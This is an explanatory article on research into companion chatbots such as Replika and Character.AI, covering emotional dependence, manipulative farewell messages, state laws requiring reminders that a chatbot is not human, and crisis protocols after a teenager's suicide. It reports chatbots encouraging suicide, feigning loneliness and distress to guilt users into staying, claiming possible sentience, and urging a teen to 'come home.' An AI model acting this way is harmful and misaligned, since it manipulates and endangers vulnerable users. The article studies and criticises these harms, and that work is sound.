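# Linnea Laestadius on Making AI Companion Apps Safer

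## The Replika study and the design changes it points to

Linnea Laestadius is a public health policy researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who studies how people come to depend on companion chatbots, AI programs used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a 2013 doctorate in health policy from Johns Hopkins, with a dissertation on how campaign groups in three countries tried to persuade people to eat less meat. Her university page, *Linnea Laestadius, PhD, MPP*, gives her current interests as non-medical technologies, online health communication and the commercial determinants of health, meaning the ways companies' products and marketing affect health.

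Laestadius's 2022 study was about Replika, a companion chatbot that Luka, Inc. launched in 2017 and that had more than 10 million users by 2022. Users name a character, chat with it and can choose their relationship to it, though some choices, such as partner or spouse, cost money, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, a reprint of a May 2025 Nature feature. At the time of the study, Luka's app-store description promised that Replika "genuinely cares about you."

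In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius and colleagues studied whether an app like that could damage the mental health of the people it comforts. Laestadius wrote the paper with three students, Andrea Bishop, Michael Gonzalez and Diana Illenčík, and with Celeste Campos-Castillo, a sociologist at the same university.

### What the team did with the posts

In April 2021 the team searched a public archive of Reddit for posts in r/Replika, a forum for the app's users. They used several dozen search terms related to mental health, such as "therapist," "lonely," "depressed," "panic attack" and "suicidal," and included deliberate misspellings. The search returned 742 posts, or 736 after the team removed duplicates and empty posts. They read these and excluded 154 that had nothing to do with mental health. The remaining 582 came from 500 usernames and dated from June 2017 to April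 2021.

They analyzed these posts using grounded theory, a method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis. Laestadius and Bishop began by labeling 90 posts, incident by incident. They then condensed the labels into broader codes, eventually more than 70, with names like "Missing Replika" and "Replika making threats." Bishop applied the codes to every post while the coding team met weekly to discuss them. Before each meeting, Laestadius and Gonzalez independently coded another 20 posts as a check. The team identified one central category from the codes, emotional dependence. In the psychology of couples, this term means an excessive attachment to a partner that continues even though the person finds it harmful.

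Of the 582 posts, 218 described harmful experiences and 144 described positive ones, with some posts containing both. These figures can't support an overall judgment of Replika, because the team chose search terms with an emphasis on conditions that carry a higher risk of self-harm or suicide, so the sample leans toward harmful experiences. The posters also selected themselves, and Laestadius and colleagues warn that these users' stories may differ from those of the average user. Because Reddit is anonymous, there are no reliable ages or diagnoses. The posts describe a kind of harm in detail and are good evidence that it happens, but finding out how often it happens among millions of users would require a different method.

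### How support turned into dependence

Users described coming to Replika with loneliness, depression or anxiety and, from early 2020, pandemic isolation. Lonely users generally wrote that they had sought out Replika because they were already lonely, not that it had made them lonely.

Replika helped some users, at least in part. Several people who described being suicidal said their chats with it had helped, and one called it a "lifeline." Few of them mentioned the built-in therapy tools. They valued the company, such as a pretend hike followed by a pretend dinner, a "hug," or a listener that didn't judge. Some had nobody else to rely on, even though the app helped only some of the time.

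The third ingredient was that Replika seemed to have a mind and wants of its own. Its messages described it as "real" and "alive," and when asked directly whether it was sentient, it could answer "I might be." It generated a backstory, with family history and health troubles. Users who stayed away came back to messages about how lonely it had been without them. A person who believes that a companion is waiting has a reason to open the app regardless of their own mood. One user, who worried about becoming "addicted," felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and pictured it sitting by the phone. When another user told Replika they planned to delete the app, it "began to cry" in its reply. The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

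Laestadius and colleagues call this role-taking, meaning that the user adopts the chatbot's point of view and acts on the needs it seems to have. It is their main reason for distinguishing the problem from ordinary technology dependence. Models of social media or internet dependence describe people who keep using a product although it harms them. These models don't account for users who consider the product's own interests, because hardly anyone worries about the feelings of a social media app. The team concludes that help for a dependent user should resemble help for someone in a bad relationship more than treatment for internet overuse, and should allow for a chatbot that tries to stop the user from leaving.

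Knowing that Replika was software only partly protected people. One user wrote that "she's not real" but also that the two of them "really" loved each other.

The order of events, from need to relief to obligation, is an interpretation. Most of the posts describe a single moment, and the study did not follow anyone from first download to dependence. The authors acknowledge that they cannot model the process from such data.

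### A change for each harm

Bad replies to users in distress are the harm with the plainest remedy. Users posted screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or violence. One asked whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, and Replika answered, "it would, yes." Lesser failures, such as calling a user in crisis "boring," mattered more than they would have from a casual acquaintance, because some of these users had made Replika their main support. One who was close to self-harm had no "real people" to talk to and found that the replies were making things worse. Laestadius and her coauthors recommend improving the language model so that it stops producing such replies. They do not propose a crisis protocol, meaning a set procedure for detecting talk of suicide and directing the user to human help, but one follows naturally from their finding.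 Luka has since claimed some progress on both. Scientific American cites a 2023 safety page where the company said it had tuned its models to respond more safely to mentions of self-harm and had given users a button for outside help.

Replika's more distinctive fault is that it simulates having needs. Users called it "clingy" and "toxic" and compared it to an abusive partner. Its messages sometimes said it was depressed or described wanting to die, and users who were unwell themselves tried to care for it. Some believed they had made it ill. One felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika but could not delete it because it was their best friend.

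Laestadius and colleagues write that "the emotionally demanding nature of Replika is not inherent," since a chatbot has neither needs nor feelings. This is a statement about the technology, but a designer could readily infer from it that the chatbot should be stopped from claiming that it is lonely or would be hurt by a goodbye.

Later evidence supports the inference. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had an AI model play the user, hold four exchanges with a companion and then sign off, 200 times on each of six apps. Replika answered 31% of the farewells with some form of emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz and 13.5% for Chai, and the average over the five mainstream apps was 37.4%. Roughly a fifth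 of the manipulative replies implied that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion app can respond to a farewell without manipulation. Unlike the other five, Flourish had no paid extras at the time, and the audit cannot determine whether its business model, purpose or engineering explains the result.

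The same researchers ran an experiment that comes close to testing the removal of simulated needs. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion and then say goodbye, and they randomly varied its reply. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they sent 0.93, the smallest increase among the five manipulative replies. After a reply hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say, they sent 3.60. In a further experiment, needy and coercive language produced some of the largest increases in people's intention to quit the app and to speak badly of it. These results suggest that a company would lose fairly little by dropping the neediness.

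Guilt explained none of the extra messages, which seems to conflict with the Replika posts. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, since people have little reason to feel guilty after 15 minutes with a character they had just met. The experiment therefore probably understates the pull on someone who has confided in the same character for a year. It also measured engagement rather than mental health.

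The remaining fault in Replika's design was ambiguity about whether the chatbot was sentient. Laestadius and colleagues call Luka's vagueness "seemingly intentional" and state that developers of mental health chatbots have an ethical obligation to avoid deception and to tell users they are talking to an AI. They also object to Replika's advertising. Team members received Instagram ads for the app, including one in which the character texted a selfie and promised to dream about the user. They propose no rule for such ads, so a requirement for honest marketing is again an inference from their criticism.

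A notice at the start of use would meet the obligation they state. They do not discuss whether repeating it during use would help. But the posts suggest that a notice would not solve most of the problem, because users who fully accepted that Replika was an AI still felt guilty about neglecting it. An app can disclose on its first screen that it is software and still generate "I miss you" on the second, which invites role-taking.

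Some distress came from changes to the app itself, including a 2020 paywall. In response to these changes, the authors only ask what duty developers have to preserve access. Their last recommendation is that developers be more transparent and seek input from users, ethicists, mental health professionals and engineers. They don't specify what a company should publish or how much weight it should give this outside advice.

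### How humanlike a companion has to be

Laestadius and colleagues ask whether a companion without these faults would still be any use to a lonely person, but they do not answer the question. They suspect that the same mimicry produces both the comfort and the harm, and to support this they compare Replika with Mitsuku, a less sophisticated chatbot. A 2021 study by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis found that people who chatted with Mitsuku over time did not become friends with it. Mitsuku was predictable, had no shared history with them, and neither offered intimate disclosures nor drew them out. Laestadius and colleagues conclude that such chatbots seem to have neither the benefits of Replika nor its harms.

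The comparison between Mitsuku and Replika is weaker than it looks because the two differ in several ways at once, so it can't isolate the effect of claims of need. A companion could remember the name of a user's sister and ask how the job interview went without saying it had been lonely all afternoon. If users get most of their comfort from memory and attentiveness, designers could remove simulated needs without much loss of comfort.

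There is some reason to expect a drawback, though, because part of what users liked about Replika was being needed. One described how they and the chatbot helped each other "get through the day." Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) argue in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that people benefit from supporting and making sacrifices for a partner, and that chatbots cannot provide this because they have no tangible needs and make only superficial requests. In the Replika posts, however, some users did not find the requests superficial and put them ahead of their own distress, although no partner benefited from the sacrifice.

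In her interview for the Nature feature, Laestadius pointed to a different source of danger, a companion that will validate a person's feelings at any hour of the day. "That has an incredible risk of dependency," she said. This risk doesn't require the chatbot to seem to need anything, so removing simulated needs would address the guilt and the role-taking but leave the constant validation in place. Limiting the validation as well would be a much harder design problem, because it would take away some of what users came for.

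### What later studies found

The posts stop in April 2021, when Replika ran on a far weaker language model than today's companions do. Researchers have since studied newer systems with stronger methods, and their results do not all agree.

In the trial most similar to the 2022 study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days; 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report a better effect on their social lives, which bears on the trade-off, but their scores on a separate scale of social health showed no such pattern.

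This is good evidence against the idea that companion chatbots harm everyone who uses them. It is less informative about dependence, because the researchers paid people to use the app and asked them not to share sensitive information with it, whereas the users in the Reddit posts had come to Replika in need and confided in it. Guingrich told Nature that surveys of existing users suffer from self-selection. Her trial avoids that problem, but as a result it mostly leaves out the people Laestadius was worried about.

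In a 2025 study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But the researchers randomized the topic of conversation and the choice between text and voice, not the amount of use, so people who were already getting worse may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and ChatGPT is not sold as a companion.

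One of its results complicates any simple rule against humanlike design. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those who used an expressive, emotionally engaging voice reported less dependence than those who typed, though this advantage faded among the heaviest users. A warm voice did not by itself produce attachment, which fits the idea that designers can treat warmth and neediness separately.

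*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026), is the largest of these studies to look at people who had chosen a companion platform for themselves. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and 237 of them also donated chat histories. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main purpose, yet 51% described their favorite chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner." More intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being under all three measures of companionship use. Among people who named companionship as their main purpose, the link to lower well-being was stronger for those who used the chatbots intensively and confided in them more, but the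 other two measures did not show this pattern. People with few close friends or relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and the researchers found no sign that it made up for the lack of close relationships.

These findings all come from a single point in time. Unhappy people may seek out companions, companions may make people unhappier, or both, and Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Stanford HAI, the university's own AI institute, announced the study under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which emphasizes the second possibility more than the study's design justifies.

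Studies that follow people over time suggest that the answer is both. In a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and chatbot use seemed to add to later loneliness (reported in Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). A two-year study led by Aalto University found short-term comfort and a longer-term pull away from human relationships (described in HIIT, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*). Both findings fit the sequence that Laestadius and her co-authors could only infer from data collected at single points in time.

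The literature on dependence has grown quickly. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) found 119 relevant articles and sorted 36 of them under AI dependence, more than under any other heading. They report that problematic use correlates with symptoms of poor mental health, which again leaves open which one leads to the other. Zhang and colleagues say that a system that invites people to confide in it should make it explicit that the chatbot is not a person and has no feelings, which is close to what the Replika paper recommended four years earlier. They also recommend that researchers build and test such safeguards, which their own survey did not do.

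## Laws that make chatbots repeat that they are not human

Several research teams recommend telling users that a chatbot is not a person. New York and California turned versions of that advice into law in 2025. Both states require an initial disclosure, which tells users at the start that they are talking to an AI, and they require some apps to repeat the notice during use as a recurring reminder. Laestadius accepts honesty about what a chatbot is, but she thinks the repetition could do harm.

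### What the statutes require

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and covers users of any age. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. The system must remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes customer service bots and systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency.

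The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires an operator to give "a clear and conspicuous notification" at the beginning of any interaction, though this "need not exceed once per day." The operator must repeat the notice "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions." It must state, aloud or in writing, that the user "is not communicating with a human." Mitrani reports in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 per day.

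An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), would have required a notice, in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, describing the companion as a computer program that is "unable to feel human emotion." The enacted clause leaves emotion out, although Campos-Castillo quoted the phrase as part of the law in Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), an interview with her university. As of June 2026, the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) listed no revision later than November 7, 2025.

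California's SB 243 (full text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*, 2025), in force since January 1, 2026, treats adults and minors differently. Adults get a notice only if "a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot would be misled" into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, so cautious companies may show the notice anyway. Only users the operator knows are minors get a recurring reminder. At least every three hours, it "reminds the user to take a break" and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human." A July 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required a reminder every three hours without limiting it to minors.

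On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces California's three-hour rule for minors. From July 1, 2027, companion chatbots that admit children must tell them they are dealing with an AI, in a notice "reinforced periodically during extended interactions," according to the text published by CalMatters (2026), but the law sets no interval. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the three-hour rule is deleted on January 1, 2027. The text therefore seems to leave California with no recurring reminder for six months.

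Other states have copied the idea. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve states with companion chatbot laws, though only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026. All twelve laws require disclosure, and some require chatbots to repeat it. Washington and Oregon both adopted the three-hour interval, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

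| Law | Initial disclosure | Recurring reminder |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force | All users, no more than once a day | All users, every three hours |
| California SB 243, in force | Known minors; adults only if a reasonable person would be misled | Known minors, every three hours, with a prompt to take a break |
| California Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Children | Children, "periodically" |
| Washington, from January 2027 | All users | Every three hours; every hour for minors |
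| Oregon, from January 2027 | Minors; adults only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot human | Minors, every three hours, with a prompt to take a break |

### How often a New Yorker would see the notice

Suppose someone in New York opens a companion app at 8 p.m. and talks until midnight. The app must show a notice at 8 and another by 11. If the same person instead splits the four hours into five 48-minute sessions in one day, the app only has to show a notice at the start of the first. The once-a-day limit lets the operator skip the opening notice in the other four, and no session lasts the three hours that would require another.

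This assumes that each session is a separate interaction. New York's notice clause does not define "continuing", and Gluck raises the same problem with California's law, where it is unclear how long a pause has to be for the timing to start over.

According to Scientific American, more than 90% of the 404 regular AI companion users in an MIT Media Lab survey reported sessions of less than an hour, and only 15% logged on every day. Most of these users would therefore probably never see New York's recurring reminder. They would get one notice on each day they open the app.

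The survey relies on people's own estimates, and someone who usually chats for half an hour may sometimes chat for much longer. The few who talk for more than three hours may also be the most attached. If so, the reminder would miss most users but reach many of those Laestadius worries about, which would be good or bad depending on whether it helps or harms them.

Washington's hourly rule would give a minor at least four notices in a four-hour conversation, but still only the opening one in a 48-minute session. Under Adam's Law, default settings will limit children to one-hour sessions, so a three-hour reminder would rarely have appeared.

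### The argument that reminders could backfire

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who is now at Michigan State University, published "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky" in the journal Trends in Cognitive Sciences on February 18, 2026. The opinion paper draws on existing research. Its central claim, quoted in The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), is that there is "no indication" that reminders discourage people from becoming attached. The two also explained their five-step argument in interviews and in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

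1. Users already know that the chatbot is not human. This is the best-supported step, because separate groups of researchers have found the same thing. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University talked to users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, and found them under no illusion that the chatbot was a real person. The research organization Data & Society interviewed people who use chatbots for emotional support, and they too "were not confused about the nature of chatbots," as Oduro (2026) writes in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*. Interviews and forum posts are a poor way to estimate how many users are confused, but they make it unlikely that confusion is the usual cause of attachment.

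2. Knowing this does not prevent attachment. The Soulmate users grieved when the app closed, and Banks summarized their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are." The evidence that knowledge and attachment can coexist is strong. Whether knowledge weakens attachment is a separate matter, and these studies are badly placed to detect it. They looked at people who were already using companions, many of them deeply attached, so they would tend to miss anyone who had kept a distance because it was only software.

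3. The belief that a machine will not judge encourages self-disclosure, meaning telling another party private things about oneself, and self-disclosure deepens attachment. In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee release, Campos-Castillo says that users open up more readily to a chatbot "precisely because they know it isn't human." She also cites decades of research on how sharing intimate details brings people closer. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* offers some support, reporting that humanlike features sometimes reduce what people disclose to counseling chatbots. But the step from there to reminders is weak. If users already know what they are talking to, a notice gives them no new reason to confide. It could still increase self-disclosure by bringing the fact to mind at the right moment, but that is a guess until somebody tests it.

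4. Reminders may sadden isolated users. The two researchers cite a "bittersweet paradox," in which people get real support from a chatbot and are sad because it is not human. Laestadius says that reminding an isolated person of this "may backfire by making them feel even more alone." The evidence for the sadness is reasonable, but the evidence that a notice would make it worse is thin. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, an interview by Kokal (2026), Laestadius points to Replika users who became distressed, some of them suicidal, when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. A trusted character that suddenly turns strange is probably much more upsetting than a line of text from the app.

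5. In extreme cases, a reminder may feed a wish to join the chatbot. Both researchers have said publicly that a vulnerable person who is told the companion is not in this reality might try to leave it. This step rests on very few cases. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message. She also cites Washington Post reporting on two teenagers who died after talking regularly with chatbots. Both had repeatedly written down a phrase from an online community whose members try to "shift" to alternate realities. She adds that it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether stress and mental health struggles lay behind both. Her account does not link any of the deaths to a reminder. The cases are a reason to word reminders carefully, but they can't support an estimate of the risk.

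The argument therefore supports the claim that reminders may do little much better than the claim that they cause harm. Laestadius words the second claim more cautiously. She calls it "a mistake to assume" that mandated reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, but says only that they "may" backfire.

### Users who forget, and users who half believe

In the 2022 Replika study, some users wrote that they forgot Replika was not human, and others asked whether it was sentient. This complicates the first step, because reminders seem intended for these users.

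In answer to the second group, Laestadius told Kokal that policymakers may not have grappled with the fact that a person can know a chatbot is not human and "still maybe feel like it's still a bit sentient." *Beyond humanism*, an article on relationships between humans and chatbots, similarly describes users who know they are conversing with a computer but can feel they are talking to "someone."

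If she is right, New York's notice corrects a mistake that few users make. A person can accept that they are "not communicating with a human" and still believe that Replika is some other kind of being that gets lonely when they are away. The sentence about emotion in the 2025 Assembly bill would have addressed that belief, but it might not have changed anyone's behavior. Some Replika users felt guilty about neglecting the chatbot even though they described it as not real.

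Adam's Law addresses the problem more directly, though only for children. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human." This restricts what the chatbot says instead of adding a notice that contradicts it, an approach the Replika findings also suggest.

Her answer doesn't cover users who forget, during a long conversation, that they are talking to a chatbot. A reminder gives them the information they lack. The notice probably works as legislators intended for a small group of users, but nobody in this debate has good figures on how large that group is.

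### The case for repeating it

Legislators assume that people will depend less on a chatbot if they are repeatedly reminded that it is not human. They also argue that the problem is urgent. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that after Adam's Law was signed, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote it, spoke of a youth mental health crisis that every parent of teenagers in the legislature had seen firsthand. That is a reason to act before the research is complete, but it applies to any safeguard, not just reminders.

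A health advisory on AI from an expert panel of the American Psychological Association also encourages developers to build in regular reminders that chatbots are not human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticize that advice along with the state laws.

Oduro of Data & Society agrees with Laestadius and Campos-Castillo that most users know they are not talking to a human, and concludes that a notice saying so is not the most effective way to prevent isolation or harm. She still recommends "regular, accessible reminders," but about the system's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. She wants them to appear during "emotionally heavy exchanges," when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most dangerous.

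The objection that a reminder only repeats what users already know does not apply to Oduro's version, because many users may not know the warning signs of dependence on a chatbot. The objection about distress still applies, because reading a list of these signs at a bad moment might upset a lonely person even more than the words "not a human."

California's and Oregon's laws also include a prompt to take a break. This could work simply by interrupting a long session, and nothing in the five steps counts against it. Washington's law includes the reminder but not the break prompt, although Laestadius's argument implies that the break prompt would be the better one to keep.

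An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning users to see a notice that the chatbot is not human, a prompt to take a break, a list of warning signs or no message. It would then measure their self-disclosure, loneliness and attachment. In February 2026 Laestadius said the evidence "does not currently support" the idea that reminders prevent attachment, and both researchers called for studies of how and when to deliver the reminders.

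### What Laestadius would keep and add

Laestadius told Kokal that she is "fully supportive of guardrails" and that a chatbot should never lie to a user about whether it is human. She also said that companies market chatbots in ways that leave their nature ambiguous and that this "should be prohibited." That goes further than her 2022 paper, which proposed no rule for marketing. An initial disclosure is consistent with these views.

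Washington will require reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks, or otherwise contradicting the disclosure that it is not human. Several other states ban such claims only when the user is a minor. New York's notice clause and SB 243 have no equivalent rule, so an app could display the required notice and then generate a message that denies it without violating either provision.

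She would also keep some reminders, but time them to suit the conversation. In her university's release, she says researchers need to find out "when reminders should be sent and when they should be paused." The two researchers suggest that a reminder is less risky in a less emotional conversation than when someone has turned to the chatbot out of loneliness.

Delaying a reminder because a user is in distress would be hard to reconcile with New York's law. The law requires reminders "at least every three hours" and has no exception for distress, so a company that delayed one would risk a penalty. The app would also have to assess how emotional a conversation is, and the people who rely on it most for comfort might hardly ever see a reminder. A workable rule would probably need to limit how long the app could wait.

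Her last proposal addresses the lack of evidence on whether the reminders help. The most important people to study are in emotional crisis while they use a chatbot, which researchers can't easily reproduce in a laboratory and would struggle to get ethical approval to study. The major chatbot companies already have the relevant data. "In an ideal world," Laestadius said, they would open it to researchers and commit to disclosing the findings "regardless of what those are." Without that commitment, a company could publish only the results that suit it. California will require annual reports from July 2027, but SB 243 limits them to crisis referrals and the protocols for handling talk of suicide, so they won't show whether a reminder helped anyone.

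## Character.AI, crisis responses and the protection of minors

The New York and California laws also address the risk of suicide, a more urgent danger than confusion about what a chatbot is. The best-known death connected with a companion chatbot is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

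### The Setzer case and what followed

Most of the public account of the case comes from Garcia's complaint. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on whether the suit could go ahead, treats her allegations as true, as judges must at that stage. According to the complaint, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes in sexual terms, and also to one presented as a "licensed CBT therapist." He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. His real therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

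Some details resemble the role-taking in the Replika posts. One character asked Sewell to "stay loyal" to it, and he asked it not to hurt itself. In his journal, he wrote that he and the chatbot would both "get really depressed and go crazy" when they were apart. If the complaint quotes him accurately, he was worried about the chatbot's distress as well as his own.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She also held that the app is a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters express. She did not rule on whether the app caused Sewell's death.

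No court will now decide that question in his case. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with several families. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a docket summary published by an app maker, Garcia's suit ended on October 15, 2026, and a Texas suit over two minors ended six days later. Families in Colorado and New York also settled. All four dismissals were with prejudice, so the families cannot bring the same claims again. Moen found no case in which a court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

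In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25, Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It limited their chats to two hours a day in the meantime and introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Teenagers kept some other features, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* summarizes measures the company described in 2026 for directing users to help when they express thoughts of self-harm.

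The company made these changes voluntarily, whereas a statute would also bind anyone who bought the company. After Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned that the limits on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### How a crisis protocol works, and where it fails

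In a crisis protocol, software or the chatbot's own model first checks the user's messages for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot then has to reply without encouraging suicide or self-harm, and the app refers the user to human help, usually with a link or phone number for a service such as 988, the American crisis line. Finally, the operator has to decide whether to let the character carry on, pause the chat, keep the safeguards switched on for later sessions or ask a person to review the exchange.

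New York's law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. California's SB 243 bars companion chatbots from engaging with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to a crisis line. The operator must publish the details on its website. These duties cover adults as well as minors. Neither law gives much detail on what should happen after the referral.

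Suicidal intent is hardest to detect when people express it indirectly. In his last messages, as quoted in the complaint, Sewell told a character that he would "come home" to it, and the character urged him to do so. A filter for the word "suicide" would have missed this exchange. To catch it, a system would have had to take into account earlier conversations in which, the complaint alleges, suicide had come up.

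In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how risky each question would be to answer. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group, but they did not reliably distinguish between the middle levels of risk, where a worried relative and a person in danger may ask much the same thing. Each question was asked on its own, so the test could not show whether a chatbot would detect that someone's condition was getting worse over several weeks.

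Chatbots can respond inadequately and fail to refer users to help even when users are explicit about suicidal thoughts. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025), in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, sent 29 chatbot apps messages expressing increasingly serious suicidal risk. None met the researchers' full standard for an adequate response, and 14 were inadequate even by a relaxed one. The apps commonly failed to give emergency contact details. Companies have since replaced many of the underlying models, so the failure rates are probably out of date, but the study is still good evidence that an app can be sold as mental health support without a working referral.

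OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. Companion chatbots are built for long relationships, so a company that tests only the first reply to a distressed message is testing the safeguards when they are most likely to work.

Laestadius's Replika study considers how much the user relies on the chatbot, which these tests leave out. Pichowicz and colleagues scored replies to a simulated user. A hotline number may be the correct reply and still feel like a dismissal to a real user whose main support is the chatbot.

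A warm character that suddenly produces a block of standard crisis text might also upset users, as erratic replies upset those Laestadius described to Kokal. This suggests that the chatbot should still give the crisis number, but keep the same tone and stay in the conversation while the person decides whether to call. Laestadius has not proposed this design, and it needs testing, because a chatbot that stays too comforting might make the call seem unnecessary.

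California requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and to describe their protocols to "detect, remove, and respond" to suicidal thoughts, according to the summary of SB 243 in *AB 2023* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These reports won't show what share of users in crisis an app detected. An app that detected 6,000 of 6,500 such users and one that detected 6,000 of 20,000 would both report 6,000 referrals. The reports also won't show how many people called the number they were given, or what the chatbot said next. New York doesn't require reports.

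An outside audit could supply the missing figures. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, found that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing and incident reporting. It recommends legislation to require more transparency.

### Design duties for minors

Crisis protocols apply only once someone is in danger, and legislators have also tried to change what happens to minors before then. Their mildest approach is to let minors use companion chatbots but restrict how the chatbots behave. When an operator knows a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to give the notices and break prompts described earlier and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. This would address one part of Garcia's complaint, but it would do little about the characters' requests for loyalty or the boy's apparent belief that a chatbot suffered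 without him.

Limits on manipulative features address the problem Laestadius documented more directly. Washington's law covers chatbots that simulate loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor tries to leave. State senator Lisa Reynolds, a pediatrician who brought the Oregon bill, told OPB (2026) that it includes guardrails around manipulative behavior toward minors and lets people harmed by chatbots sue. The restriction on claims of sentience and emotion in California's Adam's Law is also a limit of this kind.

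There are good reasons to start with such features. Robbie Torney (2025), of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, testified to the Senate that companion chatbots build dependency by describing feelings, constantly validating users and asking follow-up questions to extend the conversation. He said these techniques work particularly well on teenagers. JCOTS also recommends targeting design features instead of content. That approach may be easier to defend in court, since Judge Conway made a similar distinction when she decided which claims could treat Character.AI as a product. But this was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no higher court will review it because the case settled.

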